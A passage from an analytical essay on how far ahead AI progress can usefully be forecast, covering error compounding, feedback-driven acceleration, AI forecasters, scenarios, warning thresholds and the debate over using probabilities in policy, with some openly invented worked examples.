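The earlier example of errors in hardware, spending and algorithms gave a σ of 0.447 for effective compute. If F is 10, the useful lead time is 2.303/0.447, or about five years. The table gives the lead time in years for other values. In the last column, the three errors always go in the same direction.

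| Largest tolerable error | σ = 0.224 | σ = 0.447 | σ = 0.636 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | 10.3 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 100-fold | 20.6 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

Halving σ doubles the useful lead time. Without better data, a planner who wants to extend the forecast from five years to ten has to accept 100-fold errors instead of tenfold ones.

These figures use a typical error of one standard deviation, so a forecast 5.2 years ahead has about a one-in-three chance of missing by more than tenfold. A planner who can accept only a one-in-ten chance has to divide that horizon by 1.645, which gives 3.1 years. Uncertainty about today's level matters less, since a factor of two shortens the horizon only from 5.2 years to 4.9.

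A planner's tolerance for error in a milestone's date is measured in years. If effective compute is forecast to grow 11.25-fold a year, growth one standard deviation slower than forecast delays the milestone by about 23% of the expected wait. A planner who can tolerate a two-year delay can therefore use forecast dates up to about nine years ahead, provided the forecaster knows how much effective compute the milestone requires. Effective compute grows about 127-fold in two years, so if the requirement is uncertain by that factor, it could delay the milestone by two years even with no error in the growth rate.

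The formula checks only whether the error is small enough, so the forecast must still beat a reference forecast.

### The cap that feedback sets

The formula also assumes exponential growth. Under the feedback equation, growth becomes infinite on a particular date if the feedback exponent, ε, is positive. An exponential forecast fails well before that date, however accurately someone has measured today's growth rate. The next table shows this for effective compute that starts out growing tenfold a year.

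| ε | Years until growth becomes infinite | Years until an exponential forecast is tenfold too low |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.1 | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

None of these figures depends on σ. With an ε of 0.1, the exponential forecast would be too low by a factor of ten after 2.3 years, even if the starting growth rate were known exactly. That is less than half the five years that the formula gives.

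Whether a planner should accept the lower figure depends on how plausible acceleration is. A planner who tolerates a 10% chance of a tenfold error could ignore acceleration if its probability were below 10%. A probability that low is hard to justify after METR's report on Anthropic, but the report is also consistent with an ε of zero, and a ceiling on algorithmic efficiency could stop the acceleration early. Forecasters therefore have good reason to include several growth paths in the forecast.

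### Mixing three growth paths

Suppose a quantity, such as a time horizon, doubles three times a year. That rate might stay the same, drop to half, or start doubling every year. In the last case, the quantity doubles 3 × (2^t − 1)/ln 2 times in t years, which is 4.3 times in one year and 13 times in two.

| Years ahead | Half the rate | Same rate | Rate doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 20-fold |
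| 2 | 8-fold | 64-fold | 8,100-fold |
| 3 | 23-fold | 512-fold | 1.3 billion-fold |
| Time for ten doublings | 6.7 years | 3.3 years | 1.7 years |

The fastest and slowest paths differ about 7-fold after one year, 1,000-fold after two and nearly 60 million-fold after three, but the time they take to grow about 1,000-fold (ten doublings) differs only fourfold.

Now give the slow path a weight of 25%, the middle one 50% and the fast one 25%. After three years the median growth is 512-fold, but the mean is about 330 million-fold, nearly all of it from the fast path. Cutting the fast path's weight to 10% still leaves a mean of about 130 million. A forecaster should therefore drop the mean and ask questions whose answers don't depend on how extreme the fast path gets:

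| Lead time | Still answerable | No longer answerable |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | How much growth? About 8-fold, within a factor of three either way | Which path are we on? |
| 2 years | At least fivefold growth? Yes, on all three paths | How much growth, even within a factor of ten? |
| 3 years | At least 20-fold growth? Yes, on all three paths | What is the most it could grow? |
| 5 years | Ten doublings by then? 75% likely | Any question about the level |
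| 7 years | Ten doublings by then? Yes, on all three paths | Any question about the level |

Forecasters can answer questions about minimum levels and dates years further ahead than questions about maximum levels. A 75% forecast is also useful, because its expected Brier score of 0.19 is a quarter lower than that of a 50% forecast.

The "yes" answers in the table are too confident, because growth continues on all three paths. If we give a 10% weight to a fourth path on which growth stops within a year, the chance of ten doublings in seven years falls to 90%. A planner who mainly worries about spending too much on preparation should add such a path, while one who mainly worries about being caught unprepared needs the fast path more.

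A year of data changes the weights less than one might expect. Suppose measured growth in the first year is 20-fold, the fast path's rate, but the measurement is typically off by a factor of two. The chance of the fast path then rises from 25% to only about 54%, because the middle path would also produce a reading that high fairly often.

### Shrinking the forecast towards a reference

Forecasters who need a single number can move it gradually towards the reference forecast as lead time grows. The standard way to combine the two is to give the model's forecast a weight of

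V / (V + N(h))

and the reference forecast the rest. V is the variance of outcomes around the reference forecast, and N(h) is the variance of the model's error, or noise, at lead time h. When the two are equal, each forecast gets half the weight.

N(h) is hard to estimate because questions about the distant future may be easier or harder than questions about next year. David Bernard of Rethink Priorities addressed this problem using eight randomised trials of aid programmes, including cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy. He forecast each programme's long-run effects from early results, at lead times of 1 to 20 years, and compared the forecasts with the later results. He also held the difficulty of the question constant by forecasting the same outcome from different dates. For example, he could predict the ten-year effect of deworming on income from two years of data and again from six.

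The noise grew surprisingly slowly. With effects measured in standard deviations, the squared error rose by 0.0009 a year, while V was 0.054. At that rate, the model's forecast would still get half the weight after about 60 years and 10% after 561 years.

The finding that noise grows slowly is weak. The 95% interval for the increase includes zero, and the 561-year figure extrapolates a 20-year record to nearly thirty times its length. The weight falls to 10% after 158 years at the upper end of the interval, and after 68 years if the noise grows faster each year. Researchers may also be more likely to follow up programmes whose effects last, which would make the long run look too predictable. Bernard suggests that the same approach could suit AI inputs such as computing power, but a forecaster would have to estimate new values for V and N(h).

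For AI, it also matters whether V, the variance of the reference forecast, grows with lead time. If the reference is itself a growth trend with an uncertain rate, V grows with the square of the lead time, as the model's variance does, so the weight on the model stays the same at every lead time. The weight falls only if the model's noise grows faster than V.

The growth rate in a given future year is a better quantity to shrink, because its V stays roughly fixed. METR's trend since 2024 is 4.1 doublings a year, and its trend since 2019 is 1.9. Suppose a forecaster uses the longer trend as the reference, sets V at 1, and assumes the noise in the recent trend grows by 0.25 a year (both values are invented). The recent trend then gets 80% of the weight in the first year, 50% in the fourth and 25% in the twelfth. The forecast rate falls from 3.7 doublings in the first year to 3.0 in the fourth,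 for a total of about 13 doublings over the four years. The recent trend alone would give about 16, and the longer one about 7.5.

Shrinkage works well when the outcome will probably fall between the two forecasts. But research feedback could push the outcome far outside that range, and moving the forecast towards a slower trend hides that possibility. So shrinkage suits a central estimate, but a planner who cares about extremes still needs the mixture.

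### Which method for which lead time

Trends can only describe progress that someone has begun to measure. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that extrapolation is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it can't do at all, he prefers to reason from first principles, using quantities such as how much computing the human brain uses and how much training data exists.

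Erdil's evidence is a series of forecasts that assumed future AI would be a better version of current AI. In 2016 the AI researcher Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and couldn't do. It did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions, which were among AI's most prominent abilities by 2025. Erdil criticizes the economist Daron Acemoglu for the same assumption. In 2024 Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. He started from the roughly 20% of work that language models could affect, and assumed that companies would find only 23% of that worth automating. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for improved language models but not for whatever AI exists in ten years.

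As an alternative, he estimates the chance of human-level AI by 2030. The brain shows that a good enough learning algorithm exists, and he argues that finding one would take at most 10^45 operations, a limit based on how much useful computation evolution could have performed. Developers had already used between 10^26 and 10^30. If the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any of the remaining 15 to 19 powers of ten, and total computing grows a thousandfold by 2030, developers will cover 3 of them, which gives a chance of 16% to 20%. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, but expects the true chance to be significantly higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

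An error in the growth rate has little effect on the estimate. If computing grows ten times more than he assumes, his unhalved estimate rises by only five to seven percentage points. The estimate depends far more on the upper limit. With a limit of 10^35 instead of 10^45, the same calculation gives 33% to 60%. Forecasting from first principles therefore replaces an error that compounds every year with a large error that is there from the start. This makes it worse for a one-year forecast but may make it better for a ten-year one.

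Cotra's *Biological Anchors* also reasoned from the brain, and its median forecast moved by a decade or more within two years. Reasoning from first principles therefore has no clear record of success at long lead times. Erdil's argument gives a better reason to avoid extending trends "beyond a horizon of a few years" than to trust first-principles reasoning instead.

A forecaster can extend a measured trend for the first year or two, while the plausible growth paths are still close together. From about two to five years, a mixture is safer, with questions limited to minimum levels and dates. Beyond that, first principles and base rates can give rough probabilities for a milestone, but they can't be expected to predict a capability level.

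### Where forecasters stop

Few AI forecasters say how far ahead they are willing to forecast. *AI Capabilities Forecasts*, a post on a personal blog, stops at ten years. Its author thinks the most important advances will either come within that time or become much harder to predict. The post gives a 15% chance of AI that outperforms most people at most tasks within two years, 30% within five and 40% within ten.

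These probabilities imply a yearly chance of about 7% for the first five years and 3% for the next five. The author explains that if this kind of AI hasn't arrived after five years, current methods have probably reached their limit, and progress will need breakthroughs that nobody can predict. From then on the forecast is little more than a base rate, so its useful lead time may be closer to five years than ten.

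When growth is steady, small errors in an exponential can cause massive errors in levels, not in dates as the post also says. They cause massive errors in dates only when growth slows so much that the milestone moves further into the future, or when small differences in ε determine how soon growth explodes.

Weather forecasters have a much firmer limit. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* puts it at about 15 days, after which chaos in the atmosphere makes forecasts no better than random. According to *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, a Bank of Canada study, meteorologists don't normally publish forecasts so far ahead that they add no information beyond the long-run average. Economists had no generally accepted limit of this kind.

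*How far can we forecast?* (Breitung and Knüppel, 2018) introduces a test for how far ahead a forecast is useful. The test compares the forecast's mean squared error with the variance of the outcome around its own average. If the error isn't clearly smaller, the forecast counts as no better than the average. The test starts with forecasts one quarter ahead and moves to longer lead times until one fails. The last lead time that passes is the limit. For professional forecasts of economic growth in the G7 countries and the euro area, the limit was only two quarters on average.

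The limit also depends on how the quantity is defined. Breitung and Knüppel cite an earlier finding that forecasts of quarter-to-quarter growth are not very informative beyond one quarter ahead, while forecasts of growth over a whole year are informative up to about four quarters.

Nobody can run this test properly on AI yet. A series with a strong trend looks predictable even when the forecaster has no skill, so the test has to use yearly changes instead of levels. METR's record covers only about seven yearly changes, and very few people published a forecast for each one. The short limit on useful forecasts of economic growth is still a useful warning, because economists have far more data and forecast a much steadier quantity.

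### What could lengthen the useful lead time

As Catt showed, the available information limits even a perfect method. Under the formula for effective compute, perfect knowledge of hardware and spending would extend the lead time from about five years to only 5.7, while halving the error in estimates of algorithmic progress would extend it to 8.3. Researchers could help reduce that error by measuring progress at the frontier separately from the resources needed to catch up with it.

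Reducing the error by waiting for a longer record is slow. In Farmer and Lafond's model, halving the error from a two-year record takes eight years of data. That means waiting six more years, and the pace of growth must not change during that time.

AI companies already have much of the missing information. A developer knows how large its next training run will be, what its small experiments suggest, and how much of its research AI does. OpenAI's text-prediction scores, which Zvi mentions in *AI #197*, are a start. If several companies regularly published such figures, outsiders would have a longer and more comparable series. Company plans probably help most with the next model or two, so they would improve forecasts for the next year or two more than forecasts for 2035. But data on how much AI speeds up research would narrow the range for ε, which would improve forecasts at every lead time.

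### AI forecasters

Better forecasters can lengthen the useful lead time even without new data. In a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described by Hindustan Times, superforecasters predicted which events would happen as accurately 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. AI systems may now match that skill for a few dollars a question, while a team of superforecasters can cost over $10,000 and take a week.

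In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extended a straight-line trend to project that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. This was a few months earlier than projected but well within the interval, a small success for a trend forecast less than a year ahead.

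Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the result. The company sells forecasts by human superforecasters, so it has an interest in the answer. The human forecasts date from July 2024. The forecasters worked mostly alone and seldom revised them, although teams that discuss and update do better. Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy the market prices they are shown, because forecasts from an earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a 0.994 correlation with those prices.

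The suspicion has some support. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters on the benchmark and, after allowing for the number of comparisons, found none that beat the market price it had been given. The superforecasters' median didn't beat the market price either, so the result doesn't show that people are better forecasters.

Newer contests with current human forecasters suggest that bots now forecast nearly as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals, as a team, beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. An AI system also won the Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026.

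All of this evidence comes from forecasts with short lead times. The cup covers about four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in March that the benchmark questions resolved by then were mostly those with the shortest lead times. Yann Riviere, who works at the AI forecasting company Mantic, thinks people still forecast better than AI on questions that take years to resolve, though nobody has tested this rigorously. One could test an AI on past events that came after its training data, but the review *AI forecasting in 2026* considers such tests unreliable because information about the outcome often leaks in.

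AI systems that make forecasts may be especially bad at predicting AI progress. In a November 2026 post, Astral Codex Ten notes that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics in 2026, which the post counts as another miss. One explanation is that these misses amount to a single piece of bad luck, because AI's abilities tend to rise together. The other is that the usual method of starting from a historical base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI. If so, an AI trained to forecast well in general would have the same problem. Telling it to assume fast AI progress apparently doesn't help, because it then raises all its estimates without working out what would follow.

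For now, AI forecasters are probably most useful for making the many conditional forecasts that go into a mixture. Ten yes-or-no conditions, such as whether investment continues or a new training method appears, give 1,024 combinations. An AI system could cheaply forecast all of them, which no human team would do. But about a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did markedly worse on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?" The experts whom Astral Codex Ten consulted think top human forecasters are still better at these questions.

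### How much is chance

Daniel Reeves argues that AI forecasters may soon stop improving, because even a perfect forecaster can't predict chance events such as the toss of a fair coin. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* describes his argument. In a 2010 study of sports results and film revenues, Reeves and his colleagues found that prediction markets had errors only 3% to 6% smaller than those of simple statistical models. If crowds betting real money can hardly improve on a simple model, most of the remaining error may be due to chance.

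Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, puts the odds at 70 to 30 that AI will far surpass human forecasters. In response to an argument based on sports data, he says that leagues deliberately keep sport unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams. Professionals on Metaculus, who forecast mostly geopolitics, beat a coin toss by 0.13 Brier points, about three times the margin in the sports data. Alexander's rough comparisons suggest that AI could eventually score 56 to 65 on a scale where professionals score about 35 and perfect foresight scores 100.

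Astral Codex Ten suggests that the answers to questions about AI may depend very little on chance. Whether AI will take most jobs by 2050 depends on how far current methods can go and how economies respond to cheap labour. Someone who fully understood both could perhaps work out the answer.

This seems too optimistic about dates, which also depend on decisions nobody has made yet. Anthropic's postponement of its next training run is an example. The argument for chance in sport doesn't apply well to AI either, because computing power and algorithms change through long, expensive projects that leave evidence along the way.

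For the next several years, missing information probably limits AI forecasts more than chance does. With an ε of 0.1, growth becomes infinite after 4.3 years, and with 0.08 it takes more than a year longer. Predicting that date to within a year requires knowing ε to within about 0.02, but the published evidence from Anthropic fits any value from zero to about 0.1. A more skilful forecaster, human or AI, could not narrow that range much from the same evidence. AI companies could narrow it by measuring and publishing how much their models speed up research.

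## Making decisions about the years beyond that point

Governments and companies must make decisions about years that no forecast usefully reaches. A power station or benefits system planned in 2027 will still be in use in the late 2030s, when the plausible growth paths are too far apart for a median forecast to be much use. Planners can instead assess how a plan would perform on each path.

### Scenarios

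A scenario describes one way the future could go, in enough detail to test a plan against it. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four, ranging from stalled to accelerated progress. The UK's Government Office for Science describes five in *AI Scenarios 2030*, from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off", and stresses that they "are not predictions".

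In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) consider it plausible that by 2030 progress will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Their summary doesn't say how likely each outcome is. They wrote for governments that face an "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

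Leaving out probabilities lets people who would never agree on them test the same plan. It also gets planners to think about changes that can be missed in a numerical forecast. Tim Harford retells a story (Financial Times, September 2026) about a maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power. They never asked whether people would get that power from mainframes or from laptops and games consoles, so even a perfect forecast would not have helped them.

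Suppose an agency is deciding how to prepare in case transformative AI arrives within five years. The table gives the total cost of each option, including any damage, in millions of pounds (the figures are invented).

| Option | AI does not arrive early | AI arrives early | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 300 | 240 |
| Small team to test AI models | 10 | 100 | 40 |
| Full programme | 60 | 60 | 60 |

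Regret is the extra cost of an option compared with the one that turned out best. If AI arrives early, the full programme costs least, at 60, so the regret is 40 for the small team and 240 for doing nothing. An agency that wants to minimise its largest regret chooses the small team, and it can do this without estimating probabilities.

But choosing which scenarios to include can implicitly assign probabilities without anyone noticing. If the agency leaves out early arrival, it gives that outcome a probability of zero, and doing nothing becomes the best option. An official who treats all the scenarios as equally likely gives the fastest path a probability of 25% in the OECD's set and 20% in the British one, though nobody estimated either figure. Bengio and colleagues partly avoid this problem by using the Forecasting Research Institute's forecasts alongside the OECD's scenarios.

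### Forecasts that depend on a decision

Lifland and colleagues forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". A conditional forecast like this sets aside a decision the forecaster can't predict or hopes to influence.

To turn a conditional forecast into an ordinary one, we need the chance that the condition holds. Suppose a capability has a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 without a slowdown and a 10% chance with one, and a slowdown is 30% likely. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%.

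A forecast can change that calculation. In a passage that Zvi quotes, the AI Futures group calls it "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow frontier AI development if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027. If such warnings made a slowdown 80% likely, the overall chance of its arrival would fall to 20%. The forecast would probably look like a false alarm, even if it was right about what would have happened without the warning.

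Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Sarma and colleagues give the example of Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target for the whole industry. Gordon Moore said companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve.

A forecast that assumes no substantial slowdown remains meaningful if one happens, but nobody can then score it, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the slowdown. The forecaster should also define the condition beforehand. "Substantial" leaves it unclear whether Anthropic's six-week postponement counts, whereas "a delay of at least three months at two leading companies" would make clear that it doesn't.

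Conditional forecasts can mislead a government that wants to know what a pause would achieve. In this invented example, fast and slow underlying progress are equally likely:

| Underlying progress | Chance of a pause | Chance of arrival by 2030 without a pause | Chance of arrival by 2030 with a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| Slow | 10% | 10% | 5% |

A pause makes arrival less likely in both rows. Yet a well-calibrated forecaster would put the chance of arrival at 44% if there is a pause and 32% if there isn't, because a pause is a sign that progress is fast. The government should instead ask for the chance of arrival if it imposed a pause regardless of how fast progress was. That chance is 27.5%, compared with 45% if it ruled out a pause.

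### Warning signs agreed in advance

Planners who can't predict when a change will come can still decide in advance what to do when it seems to be starting. They need to choose an indicator to watch, a threshold for acting and the action to take.

Anthropic's safety policy has an indicator, a threshold and a set of planned measures. The indicator is the company's pace of progress compared with its old rate, and the threshold is two years of progress at the old rate in a single year. According to Rodriguez, by the time Anthropic reaches that threshold, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development.

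It can be hard to tell when a company has crossed such a threshold. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old rate was just below it. But Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, concluded from her colleagues' report that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it already (quoted by thezvi).

If the error is roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 leaves about a 40% chance that the true pace was above 2. A company that waits for the central estimate to reach 2 would not have acted, but one that acts once there is a 25% chance that the pace is above 2 would have. With this much error, the second company would act at any estimate above about 1.8. An agreement on a threshold should therefore also specify how likely it must be that the threshold has been passed before a company acts.

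The threshold must also leave enough time to act. Under the feedback equation, once the pace has doubled, the time left until growth becomes infinite equals the time the doubling took. If we count from December 2024, the middle of METR's earlier period, Anthropic's pace took 22 months to double, so another 22 months would remain. Feedback may be much weaker than the equation assumes, or absent, so this figure is useful only for cautious planning.

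Anthropic wants its security measures in place by the time it reaches the threshold, so it needs an earlier sign to start work on them. If the measures take a year, it would have to start, on the same growth path, when the pace was only about 1.3 times the old rate. With an error as large as METR's, that increase would be hard to distinguish from no speed-up. Anyone whose preparations take longer than the warning they can expect has to start before the warning comes.

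Sarma and colleagues suggest other warning signs, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Either should make planners reconsider any plan that assumes transformative AI is far off. But Sarma and colleagues advise against automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks that were meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. People dispute what a result means when it arrives, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw.

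This is a good reason not to make expensive responses automatic, but it applies less to cheap ones. A government could agree that crossing a threshold triggers an outside audit within a month, and let ministers decide on anything more expensive after reading the audit.

The indicator should also suit the harm. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can do in tests, and base help for workers on actual job losses and wages. But a government needs to start work on better unemployment insurance before any mass unemployment, because the legislation and administration take years.

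### The case against using probabilities in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the principle that a state should not restrict people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject, so an official who acts on a probability must be able to explain where it came from. Narayanan and Kapoor see only three ways to justify one.

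The usual way to estimate a probability is to count similar past events. A car insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and choosing a different group of drivers might change the estimate by perhaps 20%. To estimate the risk of extinction from AI, forecasters have used animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

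One can also calculate a probability from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from giant asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how large an impact must be to cause a global catastrophe. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns concern technology and government.

That leaves personal judgement. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to distinguish from it on a graph.

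Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's record can't show skill with very rare events, even if an excellent record might otherwise justify trusting forecasts that come without an explanation. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. This forecaster would put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, ten thousand times too high. Such events make up a small share of all the questions, so exposing the fault would take about a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

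Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the risk estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it. The logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0% for something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development and instead choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible.

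### Does the argument apply to dates for transformative AI?

Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to extinction. In a preface to a 2026 republication of the essay, they write that "being quantitative about forecasts is good" in general. Narayanan also advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel on AI.

Past events are more useful for forecasting dates than for forecasting extinction. Forecasters can extend and check records of computing power, time horizons and the costs of other technologies, but these records are little help in predicting the final step from a measured ability to transformative AI. The argument about theory applies more directly, because Narayanan and Kapoor give, as one example of a weak theory, the assumption that human-level AI needs about as much computing as the brain. Both Cotra's *Biological Anchors* and Erdil's estimate for 2030 start from the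 brain.

Track records are less of a problem for forecasts of dates. By Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning, the number of forecasts needed to detect an error in a forecaster's probabilities falls steeply as those probabilities rise. If a forecaster gives a 50% chance to events that happen 30% of the time, about 85 settled questions are enough to detect this. Milestones in the next few years can supply some of these questions, and forecasts of near-term milestones have already been wrong in both directions, so any general bias towards early dates should become visible. But these results are weak evidence of how well forecasters can date events in the 2040s.

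For milestones, Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about definitions. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast. But the question defined this as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science, and they think we can't even tell from such exams whether AI will replace workers.

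Their principle about government applies to any forecast, but the amount of justification needed depends on the policy. A ministry that bans a type of AI because of a disputed forecast date has to justify that date to the people the ban harms, while a ministry that hires twenty people to test AI models can give the public a much shorter explanation.

### The reply

In the table of costs above, doing nothing is cheaper on average than the small team only if the chance of early arrival is below about 5%. An agency that does nothing because it considers the forecasts too unreliable is therefore acting as if it knew the chance was that low. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. A reader commented under their essay that it is hard to be confident of that claim while holding that nobody can estimate the risk.

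Distrusting a forecast can raise the probability someone assigns to early arrival. Suppose a forecaster's median is twenty years away, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. On a logarithmic scale, this implies about a 2% chance of arrival within five years. Someone who thinks the forecaster is overconfident might keep the median but widen the typical error to a factor of three. This raises the chance of arrival within five years to about 10%, which is enough to change the agency's decision.

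If preparations take three years, the agency must also start them three years before it needs them, while the date is still uncertain. Zvi calls it a bad plan to assume the crucial events will come after 2027, and an equally bad one to assume they will come in 2027 without having a fallback in case they don't.

Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict others, and that a wide range of dates is no evidence that a particular restriction would work. This is a strong argument against restrictions but a much weaker one against voluntary preparation. Their rule that a policy should do good even if the risk is negligible seems too strict for such preparation, since it would also rule out fire insurance.

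Researchers may also be able to use smaller disasters in place of some of the missing past events. Harford describes a project involving Philip Tetlock in which AI systems forecast AI-caused disasters of different sizes, from a thousand deaths to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can check the forecasts of the smaller disasters. But AI escaping human control may differ from ordinary accidents in more than size, in which case we would learn little about it from small disasters.

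### When a 10% chance is enough

With a 10% chance of early arrival, the agency's expected cost is £30 million if it does nothing, £19 million with the small team and £60 million with the full programme. The small team is the cheapest option at any probability between about 5% and 56%. A sceptic who says 10% and an enthusiast who says 50% should therefore choose the same option, so the agency doesn't need to settle their disagreement before deciding.

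Suppose a government is considering whether to restrict open models, which anyone can download and modify. The restriction would cost £30 million and prevent £300 million of damage if AI arrives early. If early arrival is 10% likely, the expected benefit equals the cost, so the forecast doesn't settle the choice. A forecast of 5% would count against the restriction and one of 15% would favour it, but no long-range AI forecast is accurate enough to distinguish the two. If the restriction has only an even chance of working, the break-even probability rises to 20%.

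A weak forecast can therefore be enough when every defensible probability falls on the same side of the break-even point, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. Planners can calculate this point before they ask for a forecast. If it falls in the middle of the disputed range, a cheaper or more reversible version of the policy would lower it and may help more than another forecast.

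The harm that precautions do is uncertain too. Sarma and colleagues point out that harm from preparing too much is spread out and often invisible, unlike the harm from preparing too little, which is easy to see and blame on someone. Strict rules may favour large companies over start-ups, for example, and nobody can count the inventions never pursued. A planner who considers only the visible harms will find nearly every precaution worthwhile.

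### Rising stakes and falling accuracy

Another argument is that long-range forecasts can be worth acting on, however inaccurate they are, if the stakes grow quickly enough. *When Decay Meets Stakes*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a simple model of this in which forecasting skill falls as e^(−kh), where h is the lead time in years and k is the rate of decline, and the value of acting is skill multiplied by the stakes.

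If k is 0.05 and the stakes grow in proportion to the lead time, the value of acting peaks at 20 years and then falls. If the stakes grow exponentially at a rate g, the value rises with lead time when g is larger than k and falls when k is larger. With g at 0.03 and k at 0.02, acting on a forecast 100 years ahead is worth 2.7 times as much as acting on one about today. If k is 0.05 instead, it is worth 14% as much.

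For AI, k may be far larger than in these examples. In the earlier illustration, where a forecaster's confidence falls from 90% to 60%, skill falls from 64% at one year to 4% at eight, which gives a k of about 0.4. The stakes would have to grow by about half every year to offset that decline. Those numbers were invented too, but researchers could estimate the real k by scoring old forecasts of AI benchmarks at different lead times, as the essay proposes.

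The main objection, which the essay also raises, is that the decisions with the highest stakes may be the hardest to forecast. Suppose half of all decisions have stakes of 10 and a forecasting skill of 0.1, and the other half have stakes of 1 and a skill of 0.9. Multiplying the average stakes by the average skill gives 5.5 × 0.5, or 2.75. The true average value is (10 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.9)/2, or 0.95, so the simple calculation makes acting look almost three times as valuable as it is. AI that speeds up its own development could well be such a case, because it would both raise the stakes and make growth harder to predict.

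The model also implies that large enough stakes justify acting on almost any probability. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward justifies believing in God however small the chance that he exists. The essay's answer is to favour actions that would help under many assumptions, and to keep long-term commitments reversible until related short-term forecasts have proved accurate. This is sensible, partly because acting on a wrong forecast can do harm, but the model treats a forecast with no skill as merely worthless.
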